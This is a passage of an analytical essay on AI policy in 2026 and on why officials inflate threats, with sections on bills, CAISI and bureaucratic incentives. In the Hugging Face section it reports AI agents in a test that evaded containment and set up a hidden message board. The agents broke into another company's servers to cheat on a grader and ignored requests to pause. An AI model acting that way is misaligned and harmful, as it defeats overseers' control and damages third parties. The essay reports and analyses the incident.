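CAISI's record is different. It has published good news about Chinese models when they trailed American ones, and sometimes when they were cheap or hard to hijack. It has published much less of either kind about American models. In late 2024, its predecessor and the British institute jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an Anthropic model and announced the results under their own names.

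In June 2026, according to press reports that Budd cites, CAISI received an order to stop publishing its evaluations. A few days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order creating a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic espionage and codes, decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 evaluations still came out in July, so the order to CAISI either had exceptions or was later relaxed. By November, the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News.

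The silence covers dangers from Chinese AI too. In a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complains that CAISI no longer publishes results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna 2026). The GLM-5.2 evaluation has no section on the subject, although the administration's AI plan had told CAISI to study it and publish "as appropriate". If the White House only wanted to inflate the Chinese threat, it probably would not have dropped some of its most quotable findings.

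Some of the secrecy may be justified, since a detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers. But the secrecy also means that nobody outside the government can tell whether CAISI has stopped finding dangers, has found some that it is not allowed to disclose, or has too few people left to look.

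## Calls to treat AI as an emergency in 2026

Between July and December 2026, while the American testing centre was publishing less, members of Congress, the heads of the largest AI companies and some of their employees argued that advanced AI warranted exceptional measures. Their calls followed a break-in that OpenAI's models carried out during a test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, whose website developers use to store and share AI models and data, announced that an AI system had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or data. The company did not yet know whose AI had done it.

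Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, gave a fuller account. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found a way to leave one another messages in a shared internal service, then used that service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team had noticed signs of both in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. They rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and the agents soon set up a new message board. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and over the next few days the agents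 ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

The agents were trying to cheat. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for solutions on other companies' computers. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but they had read that the grader also checked how a model had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in gained them nothing. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, until another posted an instruction to go ahead within six minutes.

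OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It said the incident was evidence that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can get round technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, objects to the label "rogue AI". The agents took about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days, but Dubach wants readers to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. This point is fair for the safeguards, which OpenAI had lowered on purpose, but weaker for containment, because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and failed. OpenAI's claim does not go beyond the evidence, because it covers only agents without proper safeguards.

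### The kill switch bill

On 23 July two members of the House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill to let the government shut down dangerous models. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary of homeland security could order a company to restrict, suspend or shut down a model after a "covered incident". Any of four things would count:

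- the model resists or sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage;
- it hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The bill covers only models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

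The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and to an earlier case in June, when researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. The Commerce Department then used an export law to shut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as The Next Web recounts.

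The bill probably would not have applied to either case. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A government lawyer could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents were on another company's servers, but the bill's text doesn't settle this. In the Anthropic case it was people who got round the safeguards, which alone does not clearly match any of the four triggers. The press release also blamed the break-in on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later reported that an unreleased research model had done most of it, with Sol agents playing a smaller part.

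The draft on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced anything. The sponsors may well have timed the introduction to follow the news, but they had already written the bill, which explains why it fits the incident so badly. There is nothing wrong with having a bill ready, since a sensible proposal often has to wait for an event that makes people pay attention. The Air Force likewise wanted more bombers before anybody had seen a Bison.

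The power would belong to the Department of Homeland Security, whose terrorism alert never fell below yellow. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. A request that went unanswered for five days would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but an order would have no end date, and the bill sets no test for lifting one. The department would also revise the definitions of covered companies and covered models every year, so it would partly decide the scope of its own power.

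The threshold for an order is lower than the phrase "catastrophic harm" in the press release suggests. A model that hid one action from a monitor would qualify even if it caused no damage, and on a literal reading, a coding assistant that cheated on a task might too. The main restraint is that the order must be proportionate to the incident. In another respect the bill is narrower than its supporters make it sound, because the secretary can give an order only after an incident has occurred. Brad Carson, whose advocacy group backs the bill, describes it as letting the government act when a model "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe.

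Other legislators responded to the break-in more directly. According to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, six House members from both parties proposed mandatory security audits for the most powerful models. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors and gain a new post to oversee AI security. Containment had failed in July, and *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to another AI bill.

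### The companies' warnings in September

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. As well as promising restraint, they called for government-backed oversight, according to AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

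Amodei's most specific warning was that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Giving a date, in this case March 2027, makes the warning more useful, but "could" and "as little as" make it almost impossible to prove wrong, even if that month passes without a takeover. Like the 1957 figure of 500 Soviet missiles, the warning gives an earliest date and no probability, so people can easily mistake it for a forecast.

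The July incident supports part of what Amodei feared. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm". They were also disorganized. Some of them clogged a channel that others needed and ignored requests to pause, and the agents kept attacking for days in pursuit of a score they could not improve. The attack affected dozens of servers at one company, far short of the whole internet. Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the affected machines.

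Of the claims made in September, Amodei's six-month estimate most clearly went beyond the published evidence. He may know things about unreleased models that make it reasonable, but if so, the public can't check it any better than it could check claims of a missile gap.

### Senator Sanders's emergency

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a much more drastic bill. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

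*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes in its definition of superintelligence any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. People usually use the word to mean something far beyond human ability. The ban would also cover a system that only matched people, and a strict court might decide that it already covers some existing models.

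The pause has a clearer ending than most emergency measures. It would end once the department had its rules and review process in place, and nobody would have to certify that AI had become safe. The department would have a reason to hurry, because finishing them would give it the power to approve or refuse every advanced model. The ban on superintelligence, however, would last until Congress repealed it.

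Sanders returned to the subject on 2 December, telling the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". The speech had no legal effect. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) explains that only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. A declaration gives the president access to standby powers that Congress has written into other laws, and it lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

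| Measure | What it would create | Who would hold the power | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Orders to restrict or shut down a model after an incident | Secretary of homeland security | The secretary or a court; no end date |
| Sanders–Casar pause | A halt to the most advanced AI development | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | The department's rules taking effect |
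| Sanders–Casar ban | A prohibition on superintelligence | Federal government | Repeal by Congress |
| National emergency | Access to standby powers in other laws | The president | The president, an act of Congress, or a year without renewal |

President Trump, the one person who could declare an emergency, is among the least alarmed and has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. The Sanders–Casar bill had not advanced since September, but the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and Sanders plans to bring it back in January. If it passed, it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

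Sanders argued partly from prudence. He granted that the experts' fears might be "misplaced" but said that he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Openly admitting that the danger may not be real does not inflate it. But the argument still needs some estimate of how likely the danger is, because pausing a technology that more and more of the economy uses would be expensive, and caution is only obviously the better choice when it costs little.

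Sanders offered weaker evidence when he cited outages that had disrupted banks, air travel, email and an internal system at the National Security Agency a few weeks earlier. He said they might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns" in finance, health care, water and electricity. The administration said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks, which leaves open whether AI played some smaller part. Legislators have asked Trump to reinstate a review board that could investigate. Until someone investigates, the outages are poor evidence of an AI emergency.

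Sanders also had political reasons to speak. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes the speech as part of a political playbook for an issue that no presidential candidate in 2028 will be able to avoid. Voters had just passed 46 of 47 local measures to restrict data centres, and in one poll about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Because a politician could give much the same speech without sharing that fear, the speech is weak evidence that Sanders does.

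### What the intelligence agencies wrote

In the Cold War cases, the loudest warnings came from the armed services, and in 2002 they came from the White House. In 2026 they came from legislators and the companies that make AI. The intelligence agencies were much calmer, at least in public.

The US intelligence agencies' main public statement is the *2026 Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released on 18 March. Wang's *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (2026) reports that the homeland section led with drug cartels, migration and terrorism, and that AI appeared alongside quantum computing under technological challenges. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) shows that the agencies gave AI much more room than in 2024 or 2025, but they treated it mainly as something that countries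 compete over and fight with. They called it a "defining technology for the 21st century", named China as the most capable competitor and noted that armies had used AI to help choose targets. They also warned that the risks of autonomous weapons and other autonomous systems needed careful engineering before wide deployment.

The agencies' written assessment in March described something far short of an emergency. By August, according to Common Dreams, Sanders was quoting the head of the CIA as saying that AI models were "akin to digital nuclear weapons" and "almost like a doomsday device". The agencies may have changed their minds in between, since a good deal had happened, or the CIA's director may have spoken more freely than an agreed document allows. The written assessment is better evidence of what the agencies collectively endorse, but they wrote it four months before the Hugging Face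 break-in. The break-in does not support the comparison with nuclear weapons, because the AI agents stole only some data and credentials, and nobody died.

The assessment's calm tone doesn't prove that its analysis is disinterested either. In 2024 the agencies' leaders talked at length about AI in election interference and propaganda. In 2026 the subject was almost absent from both the assessment and the accompanying hearing, although Defense One notes that such material had spread in the meantime. Over the same two years, the administration and its party dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation. Whatever the reason for the omission, the assessment appears to understate this threat rather than inflate it.

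Some readers thought the 2026 threat assessment was too mild in other ways. An article in The National Interest (2026) praised its analysis of cyber threats overall but complained that it hedged on the most pressing ones, including particular hacking operations by America's adversaries. OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* defended the restraint and noted that almost every year critics call the document too vague, too cautious or not alarmist enough.

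### The charge of exaggeration

The Times of Israel reports that Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI. He has an interest in playing down those concerns, since his administration promotes American AI and opposes most regulation of it.

For years, some well-known AI researchers had made a more specific charge, that AI companies were spreading fear to protect themselves from competition. In 2023 Andrew Ng, who had helped found Google's main AI research team, argued that large companies were stoking fears of human extinction to avoid competing with free, open models. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Both men had a stake in the question, since Meta had built its AI strategy around open models and Ng ran a fund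 that invested in AI start-ups, which benefit from cheap models and light regulation.

Their charge rests on the theory of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. The theory fits the proposals of 2026 unevenly. The kill switch bill would burden only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from their models, and it exempts academic and non-commercial use, so it would be poorly suited to keeping out small competitors. The Sanders–Casar approval system might suit large companies better, because they could most easily afford the lawyers and the tests. But that bill would first halt their most important work, and it would make violations punishable by prison. Several employees of AI companies support it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thinks the most likely result of the current path is an existential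 catastrophe.

The companies may have other motives for giving these warnings. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. A company that fears losing a race would welcome a slowdown that applied to everyone. A company that has warned the public can also point to the warning later. Chief executives may still believe what they say, but their forecasts should count for less than admissions that damage their companies.

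OpenAI's account of the July incident contains several such admissions. OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the break-in, because Hugging Face had already published its own account and gone to the police before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. But it did not have to reveal that its staff had seen warning signs in May, or that it had restarted the tests without understanding the signs. It locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its training. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. An executive who only wanted to make the product sound impressive would probably not have disclosed that the agents spent days attacking another company for no benefit.

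### The cyber Pearl Harbor that never came

People have predicted a catastrophe caused by computers before. Since the 1990s American officials and consultants have warned of an "electronic" or "cyber" Pearl Harbor, a surprise attack on power grids, banks or transport. Leon Panetta, then secretary of defense, gave the best-known version in 2012, warning of an attack that would cause physical destruction and loss of life.

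The year before, Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins had published *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, which compared such talk with the case for the Iraq war. They argued that officials were again making alarming claims based on secret evidence. The warnings also grouped spying, fraud and vandalism with attacks that might kill people, so the frequency of minor incidents seemed to confirm that major ones were likely. Brito and Watkins pointed out that a growing industry of contractors stood to profit. They wrote for the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute that is generally sceptical of regulation. Another scholar, Sean Lawson, argued at about the same time that "cyber-doom" stories assumed that societies collapse when their machines fail, whereas the history of blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing suggests that people mostly cope.

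The catastrophe has not happened, but serious attacks have. Hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine for several hours in 2015. In 2017 the NotPetya software spread from Ukraine around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, a hundred times the threshold in the kill switch bill. The people who gave the warnings were wrong about the form of the danger and too confident about its scale, but anyone who concluded in 2011 that there was nothing to worry about would also have been wrong.

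Some of the talk in 2026 repeats the old mistake of lumping different problems together. The kill switch press release presents agents that escaped from a test and people who bypassed a model's safeguards as examples of one problem. Sanders moved from outages of uncertain cause to human extinction in a single speech. Lawson's point also applies, since the outages inconvenienced banks and travellers but did not cause society to break down.

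Brito and Watkins' main complaint in 2011 was that outsiders had to take the evidence on trust. That complaint applies less well to 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, both the victim and the company responsible published detailed accounts within six weeks, and the accounts agree on the essentials.

### Whether the danger has grown

Two sets of AI agents are known to have attacked outsiders in July 2026, OpenAI's and those in the British institute's hacking challenge. The British case mainly involved an Anthropic model, so the behaviour is not limited to one developer's models. The testers had lowered or removed safeguards in both cases, so neither incident is much evidence of how models behave for ordinary customers. Together they are good evidence that capable agents will sometimes attack strangers to finish a task, and that competent organisations can fail to contain them. Hugging Face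 correctly concluded that autonomous AI hacking is "no longer theoretical".

The number of software flaws recorded each year has also jumped. By mid-November, the 2026 count had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to the technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

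The steady share should offer little reassurance, because if it holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. At 1.4 percent, attackers would use about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 at the 2025 total. But most of these flaws existed before AI found them, and a flaw that a defender finds first can be fixed. The number of exploited flaws and the damage attackers do with them would therefore be better measures than the total, which exaggerates the growth in danger, or the share, which hides it.

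AI also helped the defenders in July. It helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion and reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions in hours instead of days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigators from hackers. It then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model that CAISI assessed the same month, on its own machines. An emergency rule that restricted powerful models without exempting defenders could have made this attack harder to investigate.

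OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon have abilities like those of its July agents. The company has a stake in this forecast, but the British institute's measurements support it. If open models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skill, anybody may be able to download a comparable model in 2027. Trump can fairly call the talk of an internet takeover and doomsday devices exaggerated, but that does not refute this more modest prediction. The kill switch bill does not address the problem either, because the companies it covers can shut down the models they run themselves, but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

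## Why officials overstate dangers

American officials have missed dangers as well as exaggerated them, so an explanation of threat inflation also has to fit the times they warned too little. The table compares six episodes. In one, the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s, the agencies greatly understated the danger. The table omits the AI cases because nobody yet knows how they will turn out.

| Episode | Danger claimed | What investigators found | Who gained | Who corrected it | How long that took |
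|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber gap, 1956 | 700 Soviet heavy bombers by mid-1959 | Fewer than 100 Bisons ever built, and about 100 Bears in service | The Air Force and its suppliers | CIA analysts, helped by U-2 photographs | About two years |
| Missile gap, 1957 | Up to 500 Soviet ICBMs as early as 1960 | 4 launchers in mid-1961 | The Air Force, missile makers, Kennedy's campaign | The agencies, mainly from satellite photographs | Nearly four years |
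| Soviet build-up, 1964 | Only 400–700 launchers by mid-1970 | 1,371 launchers | McNamara, who was resisting requests for weapons | The agencies, as they counted new silos | Most of a decade |
| Team B, 1976 | A Soviet drive for superiority, most dangerous from about 1980 | Missiles much less accurate than feared | Supporters of new American missiles | Historians using Soviet records | About 30 years |
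| Iraq, 2002 | Chemical and biological weapons, and a revived nuclear programme | No stockpiles and no nuclear programme | An administration making the case for war | IAEA inspectors, then the Iraq Survey Group | Five months for the inspectors, over two years for the CIA to give up the tubes |
| Terrorism, after 2001 | As many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives in the country | 54 cases in twelve years | Homeland security agencies | Outside scholars | About ten years |

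Somebody gained in every row of the table, including the one where officials understated the danger, so who gained cannot explain why one estimate was too low and the others too high. The speed of correction is more informative. The agencies corrected themselves within four years when they could photograph the bombers or launchers in dispute. Outsiders made most of the corrections when the dispute was about the aims of Soviet leaders, which the agencies could not observe directly, or about terrorists who might not exist. The 1960s are a partial exception, because the agencies could count the silos but kept misjudging how many more the Soviets would build.

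People usually attribute exaggeration to the pursuit of money, the influence of small groups with a lot at stake, fear of being blamed for a disaster, or bad judgment. Fear of blame best fits the direction of the errors. Money mostly helps explain which agencies were slowest to give up a high figure.

### Budgets

The best-known theory of why agencies grow too large comes from William Niskanen, an economist who had worked at RAND and in the Defense Department. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) assumed that officials want the largest budget they can get. He argued that their salary, power and reputation tend to rise with the budget, as does their ability to make changes in the public interest. Unlike a shop, which sells its goods one at a time, an agency offers the legislature a year's work for a single sum, and the legislature can accept or reject the whole offer.

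Suppose that Q units of protection are worth aQ − bQ² to the legislature and cost cQ + dQ² to produce. Each extra unit is then worth a little less than the one before and costs a little more. The efficient amount is where the last unit is worth exactly what it costs:

a − 2bQ = c + 2dQ, so Q = (a − c) / 2(b + d)

An agency that wants the largest possible budget goes further. It keeps adding units until the whole programme is worth no more than it costs:

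aQ − bQ² = cQ + dQ², so Q = (a − c) / (b + d)

This is exactly twice the efficient amount. In Niskanen's own example, a is 200, b is 0.5, c is 75 and d is 0.25. The efficient output is about 83 units, which are worth about 5,200 more than they cost. The agency produces about 167 units on a budget of about 19,400, and the gain of 5,200 disappears. An auditor would find no waste, because the agency really does need all the money to produce that much. (Niskanen himself reports an excess of two-thirds, because he compares the agency with a competitive industry that would produce 100 units.)

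The agency stops expanding when the legislature no longer values extra protection, if that happens before the agency reaches double the efficient amount. Its budget then exceeds its costs, and it has a strong incentive to hide the difference.

In Niskanen's model, the legislature knows what protection is worth, but only the agency knows what it costs. As David Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the agency gets its way by overstating the cost of any smaller programme, not by exaggerating the danger. But a security agency also supplies much of the information about what protection is worth, so it can exaggerate the danger too. Niskanen expected officials to spend a good deal of time promoting demand for their work, for example by citing a military "requirement" that the country must meet whatever the cost.

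With his numbers, if the agency persuades the legislature that every unit of protection is worth 15 more than it really is, the value the legislature places on the first unit (*a*) rises from 200 to 215. The budget then rises from about 19,400 to about 22,700. The agency gains almost 17 percent more money by exaggerating the first unit's value by 7.5 percent.

The model's mathematics is stronger than the evidence for it. The model predicts that when a public service becomes cheaper to provide, total spending on it will rise, because the agency turns the saving into extra output. *Budget-Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981), which presents the first direct tests, finds that existing research did not support this prediction or another about the demand for public employees. *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), an obituary of Niskanen by his former student Weimer, calls the record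 mixed, citing a 1991 book edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion that reviews the first two decades of tests. Weimer adds that the model is hard to test because its predictions depend on how closely the legislature supervises the agency.

Miller and Moe focus on supervision in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*. They show that whether a budget-maximising agency ends up too large depends on how the legislature bargains with it. In the bomber gap episode, for example, the Senate voted only about a quarter of the extra money that General LeMay wanted.

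Officials may not want the largest budget they can get. In a 1996 survey, the political scientist Julie Dolan asked senior federal executives and the public about spending on 15 government programmes. Government Executive (2002) reports that the executives wanted more spending than the public on only two, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, 47 percent of the public wanted an increase, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the executives. This counts against Niskanen's argument but does not refute it, because officials can think that the government spends too much and still believe that their own office needs more.

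Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, argues that much of an agency's budget goes straight to contractors or other bodies and does little for the senior officials who administer it. These officials may prefer a small, prestigious office close to the centre of power to a larger budget, and leave routine work to others. On this view, the officials at America's AI testing centre who reportedly moved to the White House in October 2026 may have gained more from the move than they would have from a larger budget. Officials who seek prestige still have a reason to exaggerate threats, however, because an office that advises the president on a grave danger is more prestigious than one that advises on a minor one.

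Niskanen also changed his mind about what motivates officials. In 1975 he replaced his assumption that they seek only bigger budgets with one that they seek a mix of income and perks, including not having to manage people very hard. By 1991, according to Weimer, he accepted that some officials are zealots who care about the work itself. Zealots matter a great deal in security agencies. An analyst who has spent twenty years studying Soviet missiles may believe they are very important without thinking about the budget at all.

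Budgets help explain why the Air Force was so slow to lower its figures, but they don't explain the other cases in the table well. During the missile gap, neither the Army and Navy nor the State Department consistently gave the estimates that their budgets would predict. In 2002, few budgets can have depended on whether Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets or centrifuges. In the 1960s, a higher Soviet figure would have helped every military service's budget, yet the estimates were too low.

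### Small groups with a lot to lose

In his chapter for the Cato Institute, Benjamin Friedman asks why the public puts up with exaggerated warnings. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson, whose *The Logic of Collective Action* explains why large groups often fail to defend interests that all their members share. Each member can leave the work to the others, so hardly anybody does it. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake can organise much more easily.

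In 1956 the Senate's extra money for the Air Force came to about six dollars per American. That was too little for anyone to study Soviet aircraft factories to save it, but the Air Force and its suppliers stood to gain nearly a billion dollars. Friedman thinks this imbalance is especially strong in security because facts about foreign missiles are expensive to collect. Most people therefore rely on the government, or on analysts with ties to it, to judge the danger.

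Officials and the people around them do not need to conspire to overstate dangers. Legislators defend the bases in their districts, contractors pay for studies, and think-tank analysts who hope to work in the next administration avoid questioning what both parties believe. Les Aspin, a congressman who later became defense secretary, thought many such decisions had "the effect of a conspiracy without there ever being one". Many of these people are sincere. New leaders have heard the same warnings throughout their careers, and Friedman thinks some repeat them because it seems safe and others because they have come to believe them.

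Friedman's argument implies that governments will overreact when a response benefits a few people greatly and costs everyone else a little, and will tend to underreact when the costs fall on a few and the benefits are spread thinly. AI seems closer to the second case, because a pause or a shutdown order would be very expensive for a handful of companies, while everybody would share the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. If so, the theory that best explains exaggerated fears of Soviet bombers predicts that governments will underreact to AI. The theory less easily explains why the heads of those companies asked for a slower pace in September 2026, though each may have expected to lose less if its rivals slowed down too.

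Friedman also expects the most exaggeration from large organisations with a single mission, such as the Air Force, and less from small ones with divided purposes. Security organisations also prefer threats that suit their existing methods. The Army, for example, had little reason to advertise the kind of insurgency it was poorly organised to fight. America's AI testing centre is tiny and has to promote American AI as well as examine it, so by this reasoning it should raise little alarm.

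Friedman predicts that warnings may get louder as a danger fades, because the people who make their living from it are then at greatest risk of losing their purpose. The Air Force fits this prediction. It raised its estimate of Soviet missiles after the fruitless search of 1960, but stopped arguing for a higher forecast in 1967, when the Soviets were building silos quickly. Yet self-interest doesn't seem to explain this well, since an air force that wanted more missiles of its own could have made a strong case for them in 1967 by pointing to the silos.

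Friedman also writes that each military service has received roughly the same share of the defence budget every year since the Kennedy administration, which gives the services a reason to enlarge the total instead of attacking one another's claims. This makes the 1960s even harder to explain. The Army and Navy should have joined the Air Force in exaggerating the Soviet missile threat after 1961, but all three services accepted forecasts that were far too low.

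Friedman allows that some leaders play threats down. A president has reason to do so if he wants to cut military spending, end a war, or move money from an old danger to a new one. McNamara fits this reasonably well, since he was trying to hold down the number of American missiles. But with enough such exceptions, the theory can fit almost any estimate. Testing the claim about fading dangers would require measuring the danger separately from the warnings, then checking whether the two moved in opposite directions in cases not chosen for their fame.

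### Blame

Officials who say nothing before an attack may face an inquiry and lose their careers, but if they warn of an attack that never comes, they can usually say that the warning helped to prevent it. This difference in blame can lead officials to warn too often, even if they have no budget to protect and judge the evidence perfectly.

Let p be the chance that a danger is real, a the cost of a false alarm, and m the cost of a miss. Assume that a warning prevents the harm if the danger is real. Someone who warns then expects to lose (1 − p)a, because the warning will be false with probability 1 − p. Someone who stays silent expects to lose pm. Warning is the better choice when

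pm > (1 − p)a, which means p > a / (a + m)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm (a = 1, m = 9), the threshold is 1/10, so the official should warn whenever the chance of danger is above 10 percent.

Most of these warnings will be false, but officials will still be right to give them. In this example, a missed disaster does nine units of harm and a false alarm does one. Across 100 situations that each have a 12 percent chance of disaster, warning every time would raise about 88 false alarms and do 88 units of harm, while never warning would miss about 12 disasters and do 108.

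Now suppose the official bears the whole loss from a miss but only a tenth of the loss from a false alarm, because other people sit in the airport queues or pay for the bombers. For the official, a is now 0.1, and the threshold falls to 0.1/9.1, or about 1.1 percent. Between 1.1 and 10 percent, warning serves the official's interest but not the public's. In 100 situations with a 5 percent chance of disaster, the public would lose 95 from constant warnings and 45 from silence. The official would lose only 9.5 by warning every time.

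This shows why officials may warn too often, but warning of a disaster that has a 5 percent chance of happening is not in itself threat inflation. If officials state the chance, the public can decide that it is too small to act on. Officials would like to avoid that, because they would still get some of the blame if the disaster happened. The easiest way to avoid it is to describe the disaster vividly and leave out the probability, which the colour-coded terrorism alerts never gave.

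Under the same formula, an official can also have reason to stay silent. Suppose an official bears the full consequences of a false alarm, because the minister dislikes bad news and the companies may stop cooperating, but only a tenth of the blame for a miss. Then a is 1 and m is 0.9, and the threshold rises to about 53 percent, so the official warns only when disaster is more likely than not. The American AI testing centre may be in roughly this position when it tests an American model, whereas it risks little by criticising a Chinese one.

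Fear of blame can therefore push estimates either way, depending on which mistake officials expect to be blamed for. It can explain why the errors in the table changed direction, which is an advantage over explanations based on money and interests. The agencies overestimated Soviet bombers, and then Soviet missiles, after Soviet progress surprised them. They underestimated Soviet missiles after the embarrassment of the missile gap, and overestimated Iraq's weapons after the surprises of 1991 and 2001.

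In each case officials seem to have been avoiding the mistake that had most recently embarrassed them. Four examples are limited evidence, particularly when one can choose afterwards which embarrassment to count. Honest learning would look similar at first, since a sensible forecaster who has just guessed too low will guess higher next time. The difference should show in how forecasters treat later evidence. As new silos appeared in the 1960s, an honest forecaster would have raised the estimates more quickly than the agencies did. They kept expecting construction to slow down, as a forecaster would who was mainly afraid of repeating the missile gap mistake.

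Fear of blame also helps to explain why officials usually waited for a particular date to pass before lowering a terrorism alert from orange, and never lowered it from yellow to blue. They risked much less by saying that the date had passed than by telling the public that the terrorists had given up.

### Judgment

Officials may also believe their exaggerations. Benjamin Friedman warns against accepting this explanation too readily. It flatters scholars, who can offer to correct the officials' thinking, and its remedies do not threaten any powerful organisation. Still, there is now good evidence that security officials judge uncertainty badly.

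Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, carried out the largest study of this. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), he surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were attending the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College, the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School or the US National War College. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. They made 63,130 estimates in total.

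Statements that the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They did no better than 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys.

Jeffrey Friedman scored each official by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. An answer of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68 percent of them would have done better by answering 50 percent every time. The statements they considered more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence outweighed this knowledge. Moving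 all their answers closer to 50 percent would have improved the scores of 96 percent of them.

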